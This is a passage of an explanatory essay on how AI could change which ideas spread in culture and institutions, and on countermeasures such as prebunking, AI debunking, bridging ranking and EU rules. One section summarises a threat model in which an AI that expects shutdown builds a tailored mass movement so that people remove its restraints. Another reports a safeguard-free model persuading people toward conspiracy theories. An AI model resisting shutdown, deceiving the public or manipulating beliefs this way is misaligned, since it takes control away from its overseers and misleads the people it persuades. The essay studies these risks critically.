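He had serious doubts about how bad this would be. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve with them, so society would get somewhat worse at reasoning but wouldn't go mad. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

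Later experiments support part of this, although the effect of an AI conversation tends to fade. The fading matters less for a movement's own members, who can hear the message again every week, so the tools may be better at keeping members than at recruiting strangers. A small movement can also rent much the same language model as a large one, which weakens the advantage of size.

### Institutions that no longer need people

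Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to follow orders. Voting and boycotts help too, but people can use them effectively partly because others depend on their work.

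If AI takes over most of that work, institutions can neglect people with less harm to themselves. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Competition would push institutions in this direction even if nobody wanted it, because those that insisted on employing people would lose to competitors that used AI instead.

Kulveit and colleagues consider what could happen if culture lost this dependence while the search for viral ideas sped up. AI can test many more versions of an ideology, so a harmful one could spread before people learn to resist it. Human culture might still flourish in one sense. They compare it to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the states they live in.

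The effects would also reinforce each other across institutions. Companies that profit from replacing workers can pay for campaigns that make replacement seem normal, and voters who accept replacement elect governments that allow more of it.

Retired people are hard to explain with this argument. They no longer work or serve in the army, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections rest on institutions that still need people to run them. States that live on oil revenue offer a rough test, since they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes.

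### Ideas that welcome replacement by AI

Some ideas may suit AI companies particularly well. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit discusses *successionism*, the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least inevitable. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism".

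Kulveit's explanation starts with the discomfort of building something that might be disastrous. People who work on AI want to think of themselves as good, but most have heard the arguments that it could end badly. They may also feel sad that machines will surpass human achievements, or fear being on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves all these tensions because it presents the builders as heroes and the outcome as good.

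He thinks it can spread by recombining ideas that are already popular. Some of these ideas emphasise human cruelty, which makes our replacement seem less of a loss. Others extend arguments against racism to digital minds, or present technological progress as a law of nature. Chatbots may add milder versions when they talk about partnership between humans and AI.

An AI company could come to hold such a view without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a tenth of its recruits are successionists, and 5% of its successionists leave each year, compared with 15% of other staff, who find the work more troubling. Successionists would eventually make up a quarter of the staff. If they also do more of the interviewing, their share of recruits may rise too.

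These numbers are invented, and relief from discomfort may not be the main reason people hold the view. One reader of Kulveit's essay thought most successionists never feel the fear or sadness he describes, because they have always assumed that progress is good. Another thought many of them are persuaded by arguments about consciousness and value. Kulveit replied that these questions are so hard that people can find an impressive argument for almost any answer, and that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had in mind.

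### Capture that nobody notices

People might not experience a change in their values as a loss. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), which builds on *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that this makes culture more dangerous than the economy or politics. People notice when they lose a job or their vote stops counting. But they judge their culture by values they learned from it, so they may approve of a change they would earlier have resisted.

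Sahoo defines *memetic capture* as AI gradually taking over how communities produce, choose, pass on and argue about ideas, until culture no longer serves people and they can't tell. AI can do this by producing most of what people read and watch, selecting what reaches them, and replacing the people they talk to. The last seems the most important for institutions. A new employee who asks a chatbot instead of a colleague, for example, won't hear the colleague's objections to the company's rules.

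The last part of the definition makes capture hard to test. People who complain about AI's influence don't count as captured, but people who don't complain may be captured or content. An outside measure would help, such as whether people's health and friendships get worse as their approval rises. Sahoo also assumes that recommendation algorithms have already been shown to harm politics, but the longer experiments on social media feeds don't support this.

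### A shift that an AI plans

The processes in these accounts could all happen without anyone intending the result. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* instead imagines a single AI that deliberately changes what society values. This AI understands people very well but can't seize power by force, and it expects its owners to shut it down if it makes an attempt. It therefore tries to become too popular to shut down.

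The AI begins with people who adopt new causes easily, who by the essay's guess make up 25% to 30% of the public. It then presents the movement differently to different groups, so that devoted followers see something close to a religion, practical people see an economic partnership, and the powerful see a winning side they had better join. Politicians and companies start to serve the movement because it brings them votes and customers. Eventually the rules that restrained the AI look outdated, and people remove them.

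The essay describes itself as very uncertain. The plan requires AI to stay at this middling level for a long time, with one system well ahead of the rest. If several AIs were equally capable, some might expose the plan or run competing plans. One reader added that a company could tell its AI to improve the public's opinion of the company, which would require no scheming by the AI.

An AI that planned to spread an idea would have to represent that goal somewhere, so a company might find evidence of it in the AI's reasoning or internal activity. If messages and institutions spread through selection instead, inspectors could search every AI involved without finding a plan. They would have to study which ones were growing, and why.

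### Elections, markets, courts and audits

Institutions face many penalties for harmful ideas. Voters can remove a government, customers can leave a company, and courts can order compensation. An auditor could discover that the reading charity's claim was false, and a newspaper could report it. These checks give strong reason to doubt that an institution could promote a plainly harmful idea for long.

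They work much less well when the harm is hard to see, as Meyer and Rowan's comparison between a car and a diploma suggests. Auditors may check whether an organisation followed its procedures rather than whether the procedures helped anyone. The people who suffer may also be outsiders, like the ten-year-olds in the example, who aren't donors and can't vote.

Elections can also leave a minority with disproportionate influence. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. But ordinary and wealthy Americans agreed on many questions, so the majority often got its way.

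Auditors could also come to rely on AI. If a charity and its auditor use the same model to summarise the evidence, they may make the same mistake. This is a reason to have some auditors work without the models used by the organisations they audit.

### How slowly institutions change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. An official may get a draft in seconds and then wait a year for committees and lawyers to approve it.

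Slow change also limits selection, which needs many rounds to build up an adaptation. The searches for texts that spread between AI agents ran for up to 14 generations. If a government revised a law every five years, 14 revisions would take 70 years.

But an institution can adopt an idea that has already outcompeted others on social media, instead of evolving one itself. Staff can also change how they work without waiting for a new rule, since formal rules and daily work are often separate. An agency's employees may start every decision by reading an AI summary even if its manual hasn't changed in ten years.

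Slow institutional change also protects bad rules once they have been adopted. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) says that removing the incentives that degrade research methods is necessary, but notes that institutions change slowly. This slowness makes a sudden takeover by a viral idea less likely, but it also makes it more important to catch a harmful rule before it becomes established.

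### Asking for a mechanism

Critics also want to know exactly how an idea would take over an institution. The claim that "AI will reshape culture" doesn't specify who copies what from whom, or what result would prove it wrong. Smaldino and McElreath specified this in a model where labs pass on their methods and publications determine which labs have successors. Anyone can change the model's assumptions, as Stewart and Plotkin did.

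The accounts of AI are much vaguer. Their supporters can fairly reply that a risk may be real before anyone can model it, and that each premise describes something familiar. But this doesn't guarantee that the whole loop works. If each of the five premises independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17%.

To test part of the loop, a large agency could randomly give some offices an AI drafting tool and compare the guidance they write over two years with guidance from the other offices. If the offices with the tool became more alike, or all drifted towards the same position, the tool would be influencing the institution. To show selection, researchers would also have to find that guidance spread from office to office because of its wording or content, and rule out that the tool simply produced the same text everywhere.

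### Calling an idea a virus

Anyone who dislikes an idea can call it a virus, but that doesn't show the idea is false. One reader of Kulveit's essay complained that people mostly use the language of memes to explain why their opponents are wrong, without trying to test the explanation. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, so he has a motive to find an unflattering account of why people believe it.

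His best defence is that he separates the question of why successionism might spread from the question of whether it is true. The essay addresses the first, and a separate appendix gives reasons for rejecting successionism that don't depend on memetics. One is that most people want their children to inherit the future. Another is that we don't understand consciousness or value well enough to risk replacing ourselves.

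Explaining how an idea spreads can still help us judge how much weight to give its popularity. If successionism would become equally common among AI researchers whether it was true or false, the number who believe it is no evidence either way. The same reasoning applies to the fear that AI will destroy humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that this fear appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have a secret and important insight. Kulveit agreed that its spread is also a strange and interesting case.

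Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development. Researchers could test his explanation by surveying whether successionism is more common among them than among similar engineers in other industries. However, a difference could also arise because people who work on AI know more about it, or because people who already hold the view are more likely to apply. Researchers would learn more by following the same people from before they joined an AI company and asking those who left why they did.

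## Ways to change which ideas win

Most proposals for making harmful ideas less successful aim to lower the ideas' *R* by making people less likely to adopt and share them, or by showing them to fewer people. Other proposals would change what AI searches for, or what institutions do before they turn an idea into a rule.

### Warning people in advance

*Prebunking* teaches people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it. A short video might use a harmless example to explain a false choice between two options, so that viewers can spot the trick in messages on any subject. A warning paragraph in AI agents' identity files similarly protected them from mind viruses.

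In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported a large trial of prebunking videos shown as ads on YouTube. On a test question asked within about a day, people who had seen a video recognised the manipulation technique it covered about 5% more often than people who hadn't. The effect is small, but ads can reach millions of people cheaply.

Recognising a technique in a quiz is also easier than resisting it in a post from a friend. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with prebunking games and found that players mostly became more willing to call any news false, including true news. A warning that makes people equally reluctant to share true and false messages reduces the spread of both but doesn't change which messages spread most.

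### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

AI can also change the minds of people who already hold an idea. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

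The journal *Science* later warned readers about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 the researchers added corrected data to the paper's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected data still show a reduction in conspiracy beliefs of about 20%.

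A newer replication, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), strengthens the evidence for this result. It randomly assigned some believers to discuss their theory with GPT-5.2 and others to discuss something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100 in the first group and 1.4 in the second. Among those who had leaned towards believing, 23.1% of the first group and 1.5% of the second ended up leaning against.

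But the average belief after the conversation was still 65.9, so most people continued to believe. The psychologist Robbie Sutton made the same criticism of the original study in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. He also argued that the needs that draw people to such theories remain.

The replication also included an experiment that changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

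| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly worse than the standard one, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about six points. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect doesn't require a conversation. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people in which the AI lowered belief even when participants thought it was human. A person with the same facts might therefore do about as well, but hardly anyone knows enough about every theory a believer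 might bring up.

New conspiracy theories spread fastest just after an event, when facts are scarce. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether conversations with an AI reduced belief in such theories in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of facts.

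These conversations may also have worked as prebunking. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had discussed the first one with the AI had about half the odds of thinking the truth would stay hidden from most people. A similar follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting.

The main weakness is that believers have to take part. In the earlier model, carriers of the harmful idea recruit 0.6 people a year and drop the idea at a rate of 0.2 a year, so *R* is 3. To bring *R* down to 1, conversations would have to raise the dropout rate to 0.6. If each conversation makes about 22% of believers give up the idea for good, every carrier would need nearly two conversations a year. Researchers can pay people to take part, but few committed believers will seek out a chatbot that disagrees with them.

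The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a theory and told a version of GPT-4o without safeguards to argue for or against it. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. People also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative. A second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the increase in belief, but a real manipulator would not provide that correction.

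### Showing people less hostility

A platform can slow an idea's spread without changing anyone's mind by showing it to fewer people, which lowers *v* in the formula *R* = *F* × *v* × *p*. A post with an *R* of 1.2 stops growing if the ranking system shows it to a sixth fewer people.

The best field experiment on hostile political posts is by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. For ten days, they used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers, and moved these posts up or down as people scrolled. In the version that *Science* published in 2025, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. Seeing more of them also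 made people sadder and angrier straight away.

Piccardi and colleagues assigned people to these versions at random. They didn't need X's cooperation, so other researchers can use the same method to test ranking systems that a platform might prefer not to test.

But two points is a small change, and ten days is too short to show whether it would last or grow. The experiment also measured feelings, not whether hostile ideas spread less. The volunteers were a tiny part of X, so politicians and news organisations had no reason to change what they posted. If X reordered everyone's feed, some politicians and news organisations might become less hostile to get more attention, and others might learn to write hostile posts that the language model misses.

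### Why one-sided popularity does not win on Community Notes

A ranking system can also favour content that people on opposing sides approve of, which researchers call *bridging-based ranking*. X uses it for Community Notes, short comments that add context to misleading posts. Users write the notes and rate each other's, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful.

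The system, which *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced, predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The number *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's slant is *f*ₙ. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The score *i*ₙ is how helpful the note seems after the system accounts for the other terms.

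As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the system works out people's viewpoints from how they vote, without being told who is liberal or conservative. People who rate many notes alike therefore end up with similar values of *f*ᵤ.

The system chooses the numbers that best reproduce the real ratings, with a penalty for large values. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty weight is 0.15 for *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ but only 0.03 for viewpoints and slants. The system therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can, and a note gets a high *i*ₙ only when viewpoints don't explain its ratings. X publishes notes with an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40.

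In the example below, 90 raters belong to one camp (*f*ᵤ = 1) and 10 to the other (*f*ᵤ = −1). To keep the arithmetic simple, *μ* is 0.4, all raters are equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and there are no penalties.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger camp rating it helpful | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Smaller camp rating it helpful | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 90% | 90% |
| Slant, *f*ₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
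| Score, *i*ₙ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Published | No | Yes |

A system that counted likes would rate the two notes equally. In this model, Note A's slant accounts for nearly all of its support, since the predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one. Another thousand supporters from the larger camp would leave its score at 0.1, and the score would rise only if the note gained support in the smaller camp.

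Published notes seem to slow the spread of the posts they correct. In 2025 Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that once a note appeared, people reposted the post about 46% less than they otherwise would have. But raters may take hours to agree on a note, and it has no effect on reposts made before it appears.

Many accurate notes probably never appear, because one camp dislikes their content. *Birdwatch* found that most notes were highly polarised. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X measures viewpoints along a single dimension. If that dimension runs from left to right, a note can win support from both sides even if nearly everyone in a religious or ethnic minority objects to it.

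### Searching for agreement instead of clicks

AI can search for messages that opposing groups both accept, much as it searches for ads that get clicks. *Supernotes* (2024) applied this to Community Notes. A language model combined users' proposed notes into many new versions, and a scorer trained on past ratings picked the version most likely to appeal to people with different views.

In a test on 100 posts, people preferred the AI's notes to the best existing ones about three times in four. They rated the AI's notes higher for sources, clarity, coverage, context and calm language, and the Community Notes algorithm scored them higher too. Participants judged how good the notes seemed, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI's notes were more accurate.

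The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described in 2024, does something similar for group decisions. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several joint statements, and a scorer predicts how each member would rank them. The group criticises the draft with the broadest predicted support, and the model then writes new drafts. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions moved closer together.

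*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied related methods with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It describes a simple bridging rule that ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. A statement with 95% support in one group and 20% in the other scores 20%, so it ranks below one with 60% support in both.

A search for agreement can favour statements with little content. Nearly everyone can accept that children deserve a safe future, but that doesn't settle where a border should go. Because the scorer makes mistakes, a model may also learn which soothing phrases people like without finding a real compromise. A company that earns money from clicks has little reason to choose a different target unless customers or regulators push it to.

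### Penalising false claims

A company could keep optimising messages for responses but subtract points when a message contains a false claim. Suppose a false detail wins a sales pitch 3 more contests in every 100, and an automatic checker catches it 60% of the time. Including the detail lowers the pitch's average score if the penalty for each catch is more than 5% of the points for a win. If the checker catches another kind of falsehood only 10% of the time, and that kind wins just as many extra contests, the penalty has to exceed 30%. With a lower penalty, the search would tend to find falsehoods of the second kind.

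The experiments on promoting conspiracy theories offer some evidence on whether honesty rules can work, although they changed the AI's instructions rather than its training. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points when told to promote them. When the researchers also told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the increase fell to 4.8 points. Its ability to reduce belief hardly changed. The AI didn't really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and it often argued against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts.

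The remaining effect came partly from misleading people with true statements. An AI can mention a suspicious fact and leave out its innocent explanation. Under the honesty rule, the AI's claims in favour of conspiracy theories scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 91 for its claims against them, so a checker that judged each sentence separately would find little to penalise. The rule also protects people only if whoever runs the AI wants to keep it.

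### Independent evaluation and disclosure

Independent evaluation can show whether an idea does what its supporters promise. The reading charity in the earlier example could set aside money for an outside trial before it knows which appeal will raise the most. A government could first introduce a rule in a few randomly chosen regions and let it expire unless an outside evaluation supports it.

One example is the 2024 paper on AI and conspiracy theories, which won a prize from the association that publishes *Science* before the journal warned readers about its data. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who had reproduced the main result with his students in two experiments, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that journals should rerun the analysis before they accept a paper. This would catch errors earlier, but somebody has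 to pay for the work, and outside evaluators can come to depend on the organisations that hire them.

Requiring disclosure is easier. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with certain AI systems and to mark AI-made content, for example with a watermark, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But Article 50 doesn't require a sponsor to reveal that it chose a message by testing it against a thousand other versions.

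Disclosure probably won't protect readers much. Naming an AI as the author barely changed how persuasive policy messages were, and telling people that a chatbot would try to change their minds had no clear effect in the replication. Disclosure could be more useful to researchers. If large advertisers had to publish every version they tested, what they were testing for and which version won, outsiders could check whether false claims became more common as the search went on.

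### What the EU ban on manipulation covers

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
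- The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

Most viral ideas fall outside these bans. The law applies to AI systems, so it doesn't stop a person from posting a frightening rumour. An AI-written ad with a slightly exaggerated claim probably wouldn't cause enough harm to be banned. The bans would be much more likely to cover a chatbot that used emotional pressure to make someone stop taking essential medicine.

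The line between persuasion and manipulation is also hard to draw. In PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*, the legal researcher Théo Antunes describes persuasion as an attempt to convince through logical reasoning. An AI that argues logically from carefully selected facts would seem to fit that description, even if it leaves people believing something false.

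*EU AI Act prohibited practices* says the bans have applied since February 2025, and that breaking them can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its turnover. In June, digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026) noted that no breaches had been reported by the time of the European Commission's annual review. The review also said that the enforcement rules did not yet apply, so the lack of reports is poor evidence that companies were complying.

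Enforcement has since become stronger, especially for companies that make general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand information, test these models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Makers of the most advanced models must address risks that include harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These duties cover the model and its maker, so they may have little effect on an advertiser who uses a smaller model to search for misleading messages.

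### Who decides which ideas are harmful

Suppressing harmful ideas requires a person or program to identify them, and either will make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 ideas are spreading quickly and 200 of them are seriously harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful ideas and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 180 harmful ideas and 490 harmless ones. Nearly three quarters of the ideas it suppressed would be harmless, and some of those would be true and important.

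Platforms have also suppressed claims before anyone knew whether they were true. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when governments and scientists were taking the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. People needed to be able to discuss the origin of the virus, which is still disputed.

AI judges can be wrong too. In 34 of the conversations about Charlie Kirk's assassination, the AI meant to correct false beliefs told people that he had not been murdered. Some conspiracies are real, and Costello and Rabb's team hope that AI debunking would fail against those. But that depends on having evidence of the conspiracy, which often isn't available early on.

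Even if a filter starts out fair, people have a strong motive to take control of it. A government could label criticism of its policies as manipulation, and a company could do the same to a rival's ads. Ranking by agreement gives no single official this power, but organised groups can still try to fake support from both sides. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists defences that X has added to Community Notes, such as looking for groups who rate notes together and waiting for more ratings before settling a note's status.

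Rewards for good judgement can also create pressure to conform. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), people who rate a note as helpful may get negative feedback if the system later classes it as unhelpful. This discourages careless voting, but may also discourage people who know more than the majority.

Sahoo proposes citizen assemblies to guard against memetic capture. Members would be chosen by lot, with places guaranteed for cultural minorities, and companies would need an assembly's approval before releasing new kinds of AI for cultural uses. Sahoo argues that rules reflecting only the dominant culture would speed up the loss of human influence they are meant to prevent. Giving minorities a real say helps avoid this, but people would also have a strong incentive to capture an assembly that could block a whole class of products.

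### Rules about competition and rules about content

A rule can govern how ideas compete without specifying which ideas are acceptable. In 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. The company reported a 70% fall in these messages. Nobody had to read them or decide whether they were true. But the limit also slowed accurate warnings, and anyone determined to spread a message could still send it to one chat after another.

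Rules like these favour some speakers and ideas over others. Limiting forwarding favours organisations that already have large audiences. Ranking by agreement favours ideas that people on both sides already accept, so it would have ranked the abolition of slavery low in places where slave owners were one of the sides. Ranking hostile posts lower can hide justified anger along with abuse.

Mistakes in these rules should still be easier to notice and correct than mistakes in a list of banned ideas. Researchers can test two ranking systems on randomly chosen users, as Piccardi and colleagues did, and the platform can switch back if the new one does badly. When a platform bans an idea, people there can no longer discuss evidence that might show the ban was wrong. The people who write a rule about how ideas compete also have some reason to make it fair, because it applies to their own ideas too.

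A ban makes more sense when the harm is severe and people can identify it without settling a political or scientific argument. The EU's ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect in December 2026. A court can apply it by checking what a tool produces and whether the person shown consented. To decide whether a belief about immigration or AI is parasitic, a court would have to work out how the belief affects the people who hold it, and nobody has measured that for most beliefs.
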